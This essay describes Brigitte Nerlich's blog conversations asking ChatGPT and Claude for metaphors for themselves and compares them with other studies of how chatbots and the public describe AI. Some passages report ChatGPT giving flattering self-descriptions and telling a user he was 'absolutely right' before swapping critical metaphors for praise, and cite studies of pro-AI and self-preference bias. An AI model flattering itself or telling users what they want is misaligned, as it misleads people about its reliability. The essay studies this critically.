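# Brigitte Nerlich on the metaphors chatbots use for themselves

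## Why Nerlich asked chatbots about metaphor

Brigitte Nerlich is a linguist and Emeritus Professor of Science, Language, and Society at the University of Nottingham. Since 2023 she has asked chatbots about metaphor, first OpenAI's ChatGPT and later Anthropic's Claude. She has published their answers on her blog, Making Science Public, including the metaphors they produced when she asked them to describe themselves. Nerlich earned a doctorate in French linguistics in Germany, wrote on the history of semantics, and then spent much of her career studying metaphors in public debates about cloning, the human genome, swine flu and climate change.

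Nerlich's work with chatbots is informal. She types a question and comments on the answer. In *Making science public 2023*, Nerlich (2023) traces her interest in them to Christmas 2022, when her son told her about ChatGPT, and describes the new technology as AI that "even I could use and vaguely understand".

### Metaphor, and why it matters to her

Using a metaphor means describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. In Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* (2024), Nerlich explains that people map what they know, or think they know, about a source onto a target. Linguists call these the source domain and the target domain.

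In Making Science Public's *ChatGPT and its magical metaphors* (2023), ChatGPT supplied the comparison "ChatGPT is a compass" for itself. The source domain is finding one's way with a compass, and the target domain is putting questions to a chatbot. The traveller corresponds to the user, the unfamiliar country to the subject the user wants to understand, the needle to the chatbot's answer, and north to the truth, or to whatever the user is after. From these pairs a reader can infer, without being told, that the answer is dependable, that the instrument takes no sides, and that a lost person is better off with one than without. Some of these inferences are wrong. A compass needle follows the earth's magnetic field, so the traveller's wording doesn't affect it, but a chatbot's answer varies with the phrasing of the question and may be false, which the comparison would not lead a reader to expect.

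The idea that metaphors shape ordinary thought, and not only poems, comes mostly from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), a column on metaphors for AI and for learning, draws on the book to point out that English speakers "spend" time and "attack" arguments without noticing that they are using metaphors. It adds that any metaphor highlights some features of the thing it describes and hides others.

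A metaphor also depends on the listener knowing its source. Nerlich once called a book "pop-tart philosophy" in front of a German friend, who missed the point because they had never seen a pop-tart. She worries more about listeners who think they have understood when they have not. She quotes Dominik Lukes, another writer on AI and metaphor, who warns that metaphors give "an illusion of understanding AI" to people who don't know how it works.

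More broadly, Nerlich claims that metaphors guide what people do with a technology. In Making Science Public's *Making the case for an AI metaphor observatory* (2025), she calls them lenses for thinking and acting, and also tools of power, since somebody has to choose them. She draws on an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues that metaphors for AI affect how people interact with it, how far they trust it and how they regulate it. The most concrete example is copyright, where Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) quotes Michiel A. Smit on two ways of reasoning. If AI is a brain, then training it on books is learning, and copyright holders can no more object to that than to schoolchildren reading. If AI is a mere tool, like a paintbrush or a camera, then what a person makes with it deserves copyright protection. Smit says people have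 already judged by both metaphors, though the passage names no ruling. The two conclusions are compatible, because one concerns what goes into a model and the other what comes out. But a court that began from "brain" for one question and "tool" for the other would be treating the same software as two different kinds of thing, which is the sort of effect Nerlich has in mind.

### Where a chatbot's statements about itself come from

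If metaphors influence people's judgement, the metaphors a chatbot uses to describe itself to millions of users deserve some attention. How much people can learn about the chatbot from those metaphors is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the words came from.

ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nerlich (2024), in *Learning the language of life, the universe and everything*, borrows Claude's definition of an LLM as a "text prediction and generation tool" that learns by analysing human writing. The training text includes a lot of journalism, advertising, manuals and science fiction about AI. When a chatbot completes a sentence beginning "As an AI, I am like", it can simply continue the patterns in that text.

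In December 2023, as a family joke, Nerlich's son asked ChatGPT for a paragraph on metaphor and climate change in his mother's style. It returned one full of tapestries, scaffolding and "subtle linguistic architects". In *Climate change, metaphors and me*, Nerlich (2023) found the ideas "Spot on!" but the style nothing like hers. ChatGPT could presumably give a fair account of her views because she and others had written so much on the subject. It can likewise produce an account of itself from text alone, without access to its own machinery.

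After that first training, the developer shapes how the chatbot answers in a stage called post-training, for instance by training it on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its attempts. This stage affects how the chatbot talks about itself, including whether it claims feelings and how readily it mentions its limits, and how chatty it sounds. The developer also gives the chatbot standing instructions, called the system prompt, which it receives before the user's message and which the user often cannot see. These instructions may set a name, a role or a tone.

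The conversation also shapes the answer. "What metaphor would you use for yourself?" presupposes a self with a preference, and a cooperative chatbot will answer as if it had one. Earlier turns also influence later ones. In Making Science Public's *Metaphors AIs live by* (2026), Nerlich passes on a report from a Bluesky user whose AI agent, running on a model called Qwen, would start by calling its home directory a "garden" and before long write "i'm practicing being the soil right now". A conversation does not normally alter the underlying model, so the drift from garden to soil most likely came from the text about gardens accumulating in the conversation.

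These influences mix, and Nerlich writes in Making Science Public's *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* (2026) that it is hard to tell from outside whether a chatbot's self-description reflects the developer's design choices, its safety guidelines or the prompt. So a chatbot's statement about itself is not, on its own, a report of the model's inner workings. It may still be true, since there is plenty of accurate writing about language models for a chatbot to reproduce. Checking it requires other evidence, such as the developer's documentation or measurements on the model, rather than a follow-up question to the same chatbot.

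When Bluesky users noticed in March 2026 that ChatGPT kept calling snags gremlins or goblins, Nerlich asked Claude why. Claude answered that programmers often use the word "gremlin" when writing about bugs and odd cases, so it comes readily in technical talk. That is plausible, but Claude could not inspect ChatGPT's training text, so the explanation remains an untested hypothesis.

In *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors* (Making Science Public, 2024), Nerlich writes that asking chatbots for metaphors is more like chasing metaphors projected onto the walls of Plato's cave than collecting them at the coalface.

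### The conversation of March 2023

*Chatting with a chatbot about metaphor*, from Making Science Public and dated 31 March 2023, records one of Nerlich's early conversations on the subject. The conversation began after her son sent her a tweet by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick had asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot to look up Tamarian, a fictional language from *Star Trek* whose speakers communicate entirely through allusions to their history and myth, and then to make English work the same way using American history. Nerlich's example of such an allusion is "Juliet on her balcony" for love, which works only for someone who knows who Juliet is.

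Among the replies to Mollick, Nerlich found one from a user called Mr Build It, who wrote that "metaphors are the bridges of pattern abstraction" and that LLMs are therefore excellent at "'thing like other thing' sequences". She also thought of metaphors as bridges between concepts, but she had considered building them a distinctly human ability. In an earlier post on Making Science Public, she had gone further, arguing that the human capacity to see something as something else makes possible metaphor, mind "and, in my view, consciousness". If a text predictor could do this too, that view was in doubt, and she wrote that her beliefs were now "somewhat shaken".

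Nerlich had no access to Bing, so she put Mr Build It's remark to ChatGPT, which called it a reasonable interpretation. ChatGPT explained that a metaphor maps one conceptual domain onto another based on shared attributes, and that finding those attributes takes pattern recognition and abstraction. It added that a model such as GPT-3 has learned associations between words and concepts from large amounts of text, and can use them to create "novel and meaningful metaphors". Nerlich remarks that ChatGPT did not notice the bridge metaphor. The answer does reuse it, in a phrase about "creating a bridge between two conceptual domains", but does not indicate that "bridge" is itself a metaphor.

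She then asked how pattern recognition works in ChatGPT and found the reply entirely incomprehensible. It mentioned convolutional and recurrent neural networks, self-attention, backpropagation and gradient descent. She gathered that the system gives words numerical weights according to their relations with other words. This reminded her of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who described a language as a system of relations, though she added that she might be wrong. Not all the terms in the reply fit ChatGPT. GPT models are transformers, which rely on self-attention and have no recurrent layers, and convolution is chiefly a technique for images. Nerlich gives only the terms, so ChatGPT may have mentioned some of them by way of contrast. If the reply presented them all as parts of ChatGPT, it drew on general writing about neural networks and was partly wrong.

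Nerlich next asked how all this allowed ChatGPT to generate metaphors, and she could follow this reply. ChatGPT explained that a user gives the model a topic and tells it to complete the prompt with a comparison. For the topic "love", it might produce "Love is a rose, delicate and beautiful, but with thorns that can cause pain." It said the model had recognised the patterns that go with love, roses and pain, and had used them to make a new sentence. Nerlich responded, "So that's how it does it, yep that makes sense!"

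The reply makes sense partly because it leaves out the difficult step. It covers what the user does and what the result looks like, but its only account of how the model gets from one to the other is that it "used these patterns". The example is also weak evidence of novelty. Poets and songwriters have compared love to a rose, thorns included, for centuries, so the sentence shows that ChatGPT could produce a well-formed metaphor but not whether it could produce a new one.

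ChatGPT's modesty struck Nerlich most. Its answer about bridges ended with the caution that a model's metaphors may not capture the full complexity of human ones. The conversation closed with another caution, that ChatGPT may not produce the most insightful comparisons and that human writers are "still generally better" at memorable metaphors. ("Let's hope so!" she commented.) A previous conversation had also ended by leaving the user to judge whether a metaphor succeeds. She concluded that humility had "somehow been written into" the way ChatGPT talks about its abilities, which is a shrewd guess. The caveat kept appearing at the end, and ChatGPT never compared human and machine metaphors to support it. This looks much more like a habit that post-training can instil than the result of an assessment. Her transcript cannot prove that, and the verdict on human writers may well have been correct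 in 2023.

### Her worry, and her answer to it

Pattern recognition also bothered her because she had come across the claim that it underlies human reasoning and even scientific inquiry, and she wondered whether chatbots threatened those as well as metaphor. When the subject was human uniqueness, ChatGPT replied that the richness of human metaphor would probably remain "a uniquely human capability for the foreseeable future". Nerlich asked "But will it?" after quoting this reply, though she says it reassured her "a bit".

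Nerlich herself thought that a chatbot can produce metaphors when prompted, but might be unable to come up with them spontaneously, because it has no access to the real world, no body and no experience. She cited the critic John Middleton Murry, who called metaphor "the instinctive and necessary act of the mind exploring reality and ordering experience". Her underlying fear was that if people leave their thinking to AI and stop making their own metaphors, human intelligence and reality will both suffer, and in the end "meaning will disappear".

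The point about spontaneity has held up less well than the point about the body, because ChatGPT produced gremlin metaphors in 2026 without being asked. One can reply that a verbal tic is not an act of imagination, but that changes the question from whether chatbots produce metaphors unasked to what sort of metaphors they produce.

Lakoff and Johnson support Nerlich's point about the body, since they trace many everyday metaphors to physical experience. For example, "up" stands for "good" partly because healthy people stand upright. Nerlich returned to the point in March 2026, when she called "gradient descent", the technical name for a way of training models by many small corrections, "the ghost of a hill". A model can use the term but has never walked down a hill. But people inherit most of their metaphors too. Nobody now alive came up with the idea that time is something to spend, and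 most people who talk about torpedoing a plan have never seen a torpedo. Having a body may well explain where metaphors came from and what they mean to the speaker. It explains less about their effect on a reader, who can put too much trust in "ChatGPT is a compass" whether or not the metaphor comes from something with a body.

### The later posts

Nerlich (2026) counts about fifty posts on AI and metaphor over the decade to May 2026, and places the conversation of March 2023 in a strand where AI systems are "interlocutors" as well as objects of analysis. In March 2023 she had asked about metaphor in general. The posts that bear most on chatbots' descriptions of themselves came later:

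- October 2023, *ChatGPT and its magical metaphors*: she asks ChatGPT four times for a metaphor for itself.
- August 2024, *AI, LLMs and an explosion of metaphors*: she has Claude sort the metaphors that ChatGPT and Claude had given her.
- November 2025, *Making the case for an AI metaphor observatory*: she surveys academic work on AI metaphors and records, in a footnote, a much plainer self-description by Claude.
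- November 2025, *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*: she compares the metaphors of 2024 with those of 2025.
- February 2026, *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic*: she asks whether designers are making chatbots sound less magical.
- March 2026, *Metaphors AIs live by*: she turns to metaphors that chatbots produce without anyone asking for them.

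## Asking ChatGPT for metaphors for itself

The cover of *Technoscienza*, an Italian journal of science and technology studies, prompted Nerlich's experiment of 27 October 2023. Sergio Minniti had ChatGPT draw a self-portrait out of typed characters, then asked it for a title. ChatGPT suggested "TextBot". When Minniti asked, "Can you imagine a more interesting title?", it suggested "The Linguistic Luminary", which it said would add intrigue and sophistication to "the avatar's identity".

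"So, ChatGPT now has an identity. Whatever next!" Nerlich wrote on Making Science Public, and decided to explore that identity by asking ChatGPT for metaphors for itself. The story of the cover is a warning for anyone who tries this, because ChatGPT's first title was plain and the grand one came only after Minniti had hinted that the plain one was not interesting enough.

### Four topics, 26 metaphors

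Nerlich asked ChatGPT four times what metaphor it would use to describe itself. She then asked for metaphors for AI in general, for LLMs, and for the impacts of AI.

| Topic | ChatGPT's metaphors | Critical, by Nerlich's reading |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT itself | Swiss army knife, boundless library of knowledge, cosmic observatory, digital compass | none |
| AI in general | digital assistant, infinite encyclopedia, data doctor, virtual artist, simulated teacher, algorithmic chef, financial advisor, environmental steward, robotic companion, language wizard | none |
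| LLMs | knowledge ocean, information oracle, storytelling djinn, technical magician | none |
| Impacts of AI | double-edged sword, Pandora's box, cultural mirror, force multiplier, game changer, time traveller, navigator, digital ecosystem | double-edged sword, Pandora's box, cultural mirror |

Nerlich concluded from the four self-metaphors that ChatGPT was "a bit full of itself". Its explanations repeatedly described it as assisting, shedding light and providing insights, and she found nothing negative or dangerous in them. Its answers about AI in general were just as positive and mostly named helpful occupations. She thought ChatGPT became "even more hyperbolic" when describing LLMs. It offered criticism only when asked about impacts.

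Only 3 of the 26 metaphors, or about 12%, are critical, and two of those are only partly so. A double-edged sword implies benefit as well as harm, and ChatGPT's cultural mirror reflects "societal biases and values", which puts the fault in society at least as much as in the machine. Pandora's box is the only plain warning. All three came in answer to the question about impacts, the only one that made room for harm. Impacts can be good or bad, whereas a request for a metaphor for oneself seems to invite a favorable self-description.

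### Nuclear bombs and knowledge pollution

Nerlich noticed that well-known images of catastrophe were missing, so she brought them up herself. ChatGPT could explain them. It wrote that comparing AI to a nuclear bomb might highlight AI's destructive power "if not properly controlled or used ethically", and mentioned misuse, privacy violations and autonomous weapons. Privacy violations are an odd example, since the image is about destruction on a huge scale. ChatGPT added that such metaphors can cause fear, that people should use them "judiciously and responsibly", and that a balanced approach was generally advisable.

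She then asked ChatGPT what it thought of "knowledge pollution", the gradual spoiling of shared knowledge by unreliable machine-made text. It summarised the idea in bullet points she thought were good, but added that AI also has significant benefits and that balancing these against the challenges was "an ongoing consideration".

Nerlich objects that ChatGPT never recommended balance when it was offering metaphors such as wizards and oracles. This contrast is better evidence of a slant than the lists are, because it compares how one chatbot treated flattering and unflattering images on the same occasion. But her questions also differed. She asked for flattering metaphors in bulk, whereas she raised the unflattering ones by name and in one case explicitly asked for an opinion, which invites an evaluation. If she had asked ChatGPT what it thought of the oracle metaphor, it might have answered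 that oracles are wise but that users should check important facts.

The exchange also shows that ChatGPT's lists contain the metaphors that came first, not every metaphor available to it. ChatGPT left the bomb out of its lists but could explain that metaphor on request.

The idea of pollution led Nerlich back to one of ChatGPT's own metaphors, the digital ecosystem, in which everything influences everything else. The linguist Emily Bender also describes information as an ecosystem, but she compares synthetic text to an oil spill. She argues that the harm extends beyond the person who receives a false answer, because the more synthetic text there is, the harder it is for everyone to find trustworthy sources and to trust them once found. Nerlich asks whether ChatGPT's hyperbole about itself is "perhaps also a form of pollution".

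She leaves this as a question. For the answer to be yes, the self-praise would have to both mislead people and spread. "Boundless library of knowledge" could certainly mislead, since a library holds texts that a reader can look up, while a chatbot composes its answers and may invent a source. It is harder to judge from a single chat whether such descriptions spread. If millions of people get similar ones and repeat them, Bender's argument applies. Writing about the problem also adds to it a little, because developers of later models can use a blog post that lists 26 metaphors as training text.

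### Was ChatGPT full of itself?

The openly supernatural images in the experiment were the wizard, which ChatGPT produced for AI in general, and the oracle, the djinn and the magician, which it produced for LLMs. It used none of these when asked about itself. Two of its four self-metaphors, the Swiss army knife and the compass, are ordinary tools. The other two, a library and an observatory, are not magical either, though the words "boundless" and "cosmic" exaggerate them.

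One can reply that ChatGPT runs on an LLM, so when it praises LLMs, it is partly praising itself. That reply is fair for the oracle, the djinn and the magician, but weaker for the wizard, because ChatGPT presented its list of metaphors for AI in general as comparisons that people had already made. Nerlich did not check whether anyone had in fact called AI an algorithmic chef.

A bigger problem is that "full of itself" implies ChatGPT described itself more kindly than it would have described other things. That may well be true, but Nerlich did not ask it about other things. If it would also call a dictionary a treasure chest and a bicycle a pair of wings, then it gushes about everything. Her earlier evidence also complicates the verdict, because in March 2023 ChatGPT had kept adding modest remarks about its abilities.

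Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) later tested for favouritism towards AI in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models to estimate salaries for closely matched AI and non-AI job titles, keeping the rest of the question the same. The models predicted salaries about 10% higher for the AI titles. They also put AI at the top of many lists of advice about investment, study and careers. These results make Nerlich's suspicion more plausible, although a salary estimate is not a metaphor and the models tested were not the ChatGPT of 2023.

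A model's preference for itself seems to depend on something more superficial, the identity it is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly favoured themselves in word-association tasks, but that the preference vanished when the researchers queried them through an API, which lets software reach a model without the chat app. Many of the models queried this way did not clearly recognise themselves. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured the assigned identity. If ChatGPT's flattering metaphors for itself worked like this, the "self" in them would be little more than a name in the instructions, and ChatGPT would describe another model just as flatteringly if told that it was that model.

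The form of the question can change how a chatbot describes itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports a test of OLMo, an openly documented language model. When asked whether it was conscious, OLMo answered that as an AI language model it was not, at least in the human sense. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, and only 1 of 25 entries used AI vocabulary. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it included AI content in 12 of 25 entries. This difference makes it hard to tell which diaries reflect OLMo's view of itself.

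When Nerlich asked ChatGPT for metaphors for itself in October 2023, it mostly gave flattering ones and was more guarded about the alarming ones she suggested. Her verdict is broader than this evidence supports.

### How to test it properly

Nerlich does not say which version of the model she used. In October 2023, ChatGPT could run on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, depending on the user's subscription. She describes her questions without quoting them and leaves out most of ChatGPT's explanations, though she offers readers the full transcript on request. She also does not say whether she started a new chat for each question. These omissions are normal for a blog post, and she does not claim to be doing more, but they limit what a reader can conclude.

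It matters whether Nerlich started a fresh chat each time. If she asked all four times in one conversation, ChatGPT had its earlier answers as context and would tend to avoid repeating them. It may have produced "cosmic observatory" because it had already used the Swiss army knife and the library. A cheerful first answer could also have set the tone for the rest.

Four answers are also very few. Even if each came from a fresh chat, and half of all fresh chats produced an unflattering metaphor, all four would be flattering one time in sixteen. Fifty flattering answers in a row would be much more informative, because if 6% or more of answers were unflattering, a run that long would happen less than one time in twenty.

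Some answers about identity appear only rarely. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results of asking 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Someone who asked a typical model four times would almost certainly not see such an answer.

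A better version of Nerlich's experiment would still take little effort. The researcher would give the chatbot the same neutral prompt, such as "Give one metaphor for yourself", in fifty or more new chats, with memory and personal settings switched off. They would record the date, the model version and any visible system prompt, and publish every answer, including refusals. They would then do the same with "Give one unflattering metaphor for yourself", and repeat both prompts with "a search engine" and "a dictionary" in place of "yourself". People who did not know which prompt had produced an answer would rate its tone and note any added plea for balance.

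The results could then support or weaken Nerlich's verdict that ChatGPT is vain. If it praises the dictionary as much as itself, it is effusive but not especially vain. If it gives unflattering metaphors for a search engine without comment and asks for balance only when the metaphors describe itself, Nerlich was right about its favoring itself as well as about its tone.

### Others who asked

Van Es and Nguyen (2024), two media scholars at Utrecht University, carried out part of such a programme with pictures in *Your friendly AI assistant*. They prompted ChatGPT daily from two paid accounts between 4 and 24 April 2024, mostly with "Create an image of yourself" or "Represent yourself visually". One of them continued from 24 May to 3 June with the newer model GPT-4o. They collected 50 images and 58 written replies in total.

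In 41 of the 50 images, ChatGPT had human features, usually as a robot with a head, limbs and a face. Three images showed a brain, and six showed an interface or an abstract symbol. Van Es and Nguyen found three overlapping themes: human likeness, a futuristic look, and intelligence, including social intelligence. The typical image showed a smiling helper in an office or a library, and one robot wore a hooded sweatshirt and a watch. Some of the imagery was magical, including a glowing figure with a halo. Their study supports Nerlich on the flattering tone, but it mainly shows ChatGPT as a friendly assistant, which is closer to her compass metaphor than to her djinn.

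The pictures are harder to attribute to ChatGPT than its words, because it passed the request to DALL-E, a separate image generator. Some of the shiny robots may come from what DALL-E had learned about pictures of AI. The written record has a clearer example of ChatGPT basing its self-description on other people's images. On 3 June 2024, according to *Appendix 1* to the article, it responded to the request for a self-portrait by searching six websites. It then reported what AI avatars commonly look like and proposed a friendly character with expressive eyes and a warm smile.

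In mid-April ChatGPT began refusing the prompt "Create an image of yourself", on the grounds that it had no physical form. *Appendix 2* records the first refusal on one account on 12 April and a refusal on the other account the next day. A change by OpenAI would explain the timing, but van Es and Nguyen write that they can only speculate. When they changed the wording to "Represent yourself visually", ChatGPT produced robots again. Someone who tried only the original prompt that week might therefore have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT clearly presented itself as software.

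Van Es and Nguyen published their prompts and ChatGPT's replies, so readers can check them. The article reports 18 images for "Create an image of yourself" and 20 for "Represent yourself visually" before the move to GPT-4o, but the appendices add up to 17 and 21. The discrepancy does not affect the findings, but readers of Nerlich's post have no way to find a similar error. Van Es and Nguyen acknowledge that location, language and personalisation may have affected the results and that the sample is too small to compare prompts. They do not report whether they opened a new chat for each day's request, and they did not ask for an unflattering portrait.

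Michelangelo Conoscenti of the University of Turin studied what chatbots say about themselves and came to almost the opposite conclusion from Nerlich. In *Portrait of the AI as a Young Metaphorist*, published in the Italian series *Quaderni del CIRM*, Conoscenti (2025) describes their accounts of themselves as "critical and balanced". He put 16 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Hugging Face's HuggingChat without logging in, so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers.

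Conoscenti extracted 160 distinct metaphors from the replies and assigned each to one theme. The largest theme was "tool or assistant", with 18. "Danger or ethical dilemma" had 12, "beyond human control" another 12, and "rival or competitor" 10. Critical metaphors make up 7.5% of the total if only the "danger" theme is counted, and about 21% if all three are. Neither figure is really comparable with Nerlich's 12%, because Conoscenti sorted by theme rather than tone and had also asked the chatbots about metaphors in academic literature, where criticism is common.

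Conoscenti's procedure was far from neutral. He used "Dear" and "Please" throughout because he had found that politeness brought quicker and fuller replies. He gradually disclosed that he was a researcher, repeatedly told the chatbots that their response was "highly intriguing and thought-provoking", and reworded his first two questions as the answers improved. Chatbots can be expected to sound thoughtful after discussing metaphor theory with an appreciative professor. Conoscenti himself says that the questioner's tone and phrasing influenced the self-descriptions, so their "critical and balanced" quality may be due as much to the interview as to the chatbots.

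The two sets of answers share several images. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) includes Nerlich's condensed version of Conoscenti's categories, which include the Swiss army knife, the library, the oracle, the time traveller, the mirror, the double-edged sword and Pandora's box. All seven had appeared in her experiment. His list also has a monster, a virus and a time bomb, which did not appear in hers. Most of the 2023 answers therefore look like widely shared metaphors rather than one chatbot's self-image.

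In July 2025, Shimabukuro, who edits the online *ETC Journal*, asked ChatGPT for imaginative metaphors that writers had used for chatbots. Most of the eight it listed were critical, including "stochastic parrot" (a machine that repeats language without understanding it), "autocompletion on steroids" and "Frankenstein's assistant". He complained that they were "all so negative, so condescending" and asked for original, positive and enthusiastic ones. ChatGPT told him he was "absolutely right" and suggested a language telescope, a conversational compass, an idea greenhouse and "Socrates in your pocket".

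Shimabukuro had asked for praise, so the praise is not evidence of vanity. But ChatGPT switched its metaphors for itself from parrots to Socrates within one conversation, to suit the person asking. It also used a compass again, as it had in 2023, along with a telescope and a talking library, which closely resemble Nerlich's observatory and boundless library.

The closest study to a repetition with current models is *It's Alive! What Two Studies Found About Persistent AI Self-Representation*, by an independent author, Martinez (2026). He asked eleven AI systems to imagine a picture of themselves and another of the environment they exist in, three times each, which gave 66 answers. On his measure, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.898, compared with 0.679 for answers from different models. Details such as colours and metaphors changed between runs, but a model's general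 approach tended to recur. Claude kept describing itself as inseparable from text and temporary interaction, and ChatGPT kept returning to light, language and a partly human figure.

This blog summary does not explain how he calculated similarity, and three repeats are few, so the figures need confirmation. If they hold up, we can learn more about a chatbot from the kind of image it keeps giving than from a single image, such as a compass or an observatory. Qwen persistently avoided giving any picture of itself, which a list of metaphors would leave out.

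## Sorting the answers and comparing them with human metaphors

By August 2024 Nerlich had collected metaphors from Claude as well as ChatGPT. She usually studies metaphors by searching the newspaper database Nexis for a few keywords and reading the results, as she did for Covid and climate change. When she tried this for AI, she found far too much material to sort by hand, as she likes to do. For her 30 August post on Making Science Public, she had a chatbot do the sorting instead.

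### Fifteen categories

Nerlich had asked both chatbots which metaphors they would use for themselves and for other chatbots. She merged the answers into one list, which she thought too long to print but offers to anyone interested. Then she asked Claude to group the metaphors in the list, and it returned 15 categories with 43 entries.

| Claude's category | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| Tools | digital or virtual assistant, toolbox or Swiss army knife, force multiplier, digital compass |
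| Knowledge and information | knowledge engine or information hub, infinite encyclopedia, knowledge ocean, boundless library |
| Cognitive and mental | cognitive extension or prosthesis, language model as a brain, sentiment analyst |
| Collaborative and social | digital colleague or collaborator, creative collaborator, conversational companion, robotic companion |
| Prediction and insight | crystal ball, oracle, time traveller |
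| Reflective | mirror, cultural mirror |
| Adaptive and versatile | digital chameleon, linguistic acrobat |
| Creative | virtual artist, virtual wordsmith, storytelling djinn |
| Specialised roles | data doctor, simulated teacher, algorithmic chef, financial advisor, environmental steward |
| Language and communication | language wizard, multilingual polyglot, parrot or mimic |
| Transformative | game changer, disruptive force, nuclear explosion or bomb |
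| Cautionary | black box, double-edged sword, Pandora's box |
| Analysis and processing | knowledge distillery, cosmic observatory |
| Augmentation | augmented reality |
| Protective | privacy guardian |

Nerlich thought Claude had done the sorting "very well", but she added corrections in square brackets. Claude had filed the digital assistant under tools, which she called "perhaps not so great" because it reduces assistants to tools. Next to the nuclear bomb she wrote only "transformative!" She also noted the absence of "co-pilot", a common metaphor by then, and suggested it for both the social and the specialised roles.

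Claude put the nuclear bomb with the game changer, although a bomb is surely a warning. The placement is odd because Claude mixed two ways of sorting. It grouped most of the metaphors by what the chatbot supposedly does, such as predicting or creating, but the cautionary ones by attitude.

Nerlich then asked Claude to sort the metaphors into those that highlight risks and those that highlight benefits. Claude put 7 entries under risks and 15 under benefits, and added 3 that could go either way. The risks were the black box, the double-edged sword, Pandora's box, the nuclear bomb, the disruptive force, the mirror and the parrot. The benefits included the digital assistant, the crystal ball and the environmental steward. The ambiguous entries included the digital chameleon, which could suggest adaptability or deception, and the digital ecosystem, for which Nerlich noted that one could mention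 pollution and collapse.

Claude's explanations don't always match its sorting. It said a double-edged sword suggests "both positive and negative impacts", but listed the metaphor only under risks. It also put the mirror under risks because mirrors can reflect society's biases, but put the cultural mirror, which reflects the same biases, under both.

Claude also dropped 16 of the 43 entries, including the compass, the library and the djinn, when it sorted them by risk and benefit. None of the 16 is a warning, so risk metaphors make up 28% of the shorter list but 16% of the full list. A reader who sees only the count of 7 against 15 will think the chatbots' metaphors were more cautious than they were.

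### Where the entries came from

Of the 43 entries in the August 2024 list, 23 match metaphors that ChatGPT gave Nerlich in October 2023, including unusual ones such as the algorithmic chef and the environmental steward. Only four of those 23 answered her question about ChatGPT itself.

The published list doesn't show which chatbot supplied each metaphor, or whether it was describing itself. This matters most for the metaphors about risk. In 2023 ChatGPT gave the double-edged sword and Pandora's box, among other answers. It didn't give the nuclear bomb, but Nerlich had brought that up in the conversation, so it may be on the list because of her. The source of the black box, the disruptive force, the plain mirror and the parrot is unclear. If Claude offered these for itself, it was noticeably franker than ChatGPT had been. If ChatGPT offered them for other companies' chatbots, they would suggest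 something closer to rivalry. A column naming the chatbot and the question for each entry would settle this.

Claude was also sorting some of its own metaphors. Nothing in the result shows that it favoured them, but without a second sorter there is no way to check. Nerlich could have asked a colleague to sort the same entries without knowing their source, then looked at where the two disagreed.

Nerlich's remark about Plato's cave shows that she did not overrate the list. Her readers saw metaphors that chatbots had selected from human writing and that Claude, itself a chatbot, had then sorted.

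### Fridges, circus bears and diet coke

To find metaphors that came directly from people, Nerlich searched Twitter/X and Bluesky for "LLM AND metaphor". She stopped when the results dwindled, after about 10 to 20 hits, and quoted the ones she found interesting.

Several of the human metaphors were about food. Anne Beaulieu, a former colleague of Nerlich's, compared an LLM to a massive fridge. Some items are rotten, which stands for bias, others are bland or too spicy, and a real chef knows the difference. Another user compared LLMs to a trained circus bear that can make porridge in your kitchen but can also ransack it. Nerlich especially liked a comparison of LLM articles to diet coke: "they are the appearance of the thing but not the thing itself". Other people called LLMs Ouija boards, or a "mega vac" that sucks up all information. Nerlich found these two fairly novel but not very creative.

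A reader can learn from the fridge and bear metaphors what can go wrong and what to do about it, but not from "digital compass". Some of this difference comes from Nerlich's editing, because she printed the people's explanations of their metaphors but left out most of the chatbots' explanations.

She also noticed that the two groups shared the metaphors of the assistant, the library, the mirror and the parrot. These were already conventional, though people were still arguing about some of them. One user wrote that an LLM is a distorting mirror in which you look weirder the longer you look. Another compared a specialised app built on an LLM to an array of mirrors that concentrates light. A third objected that "parrot" overemphasises statistics and neglects the models' deep, hierarchical structure. Nerlich concluded that these metaphors are not dead, since they still make people think.

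Nerlich reports that the chatbots left out "knowledge pollution", "knowledge collapse" and "bullshit engine". She found the first two omissions strange ("don't they read my blogs?") and jokingly explained the third by asking "who wants to be called that". Rarity may be a better explanation than a tendency to avoid insults, since the chatbots did include "parrot", which is also unflattering. A chatbot that gives the most common metaphors for AI will leave out most of the uncommon ones, rude or not.

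The comparison is also unfair to the chatbots because it matches their ordinary metaphors against some of people's best. Nerlich asked the chatbots for metaphors in bulk, but went to social media for "fresh and creative" ones. Someone who posts a comparison and calls it a metaphor probably also thinks it is a good one.

### What the American public compared AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, covers people's ordinary metaphors. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific, about 1,000 a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. *Communications Psychology* published the study in January 2026, according to Making Science Public.

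Participants read that people use metaphors for abstract concepts. They then answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence beginning "AI is like" and giving a reason. To exclude answers written by chatbots, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that were too similar to ChatGPT's. This left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped them by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors".

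The most common metaphors for AI were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Libraries made up 5%, and genies, mirrors and children about 4% each. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

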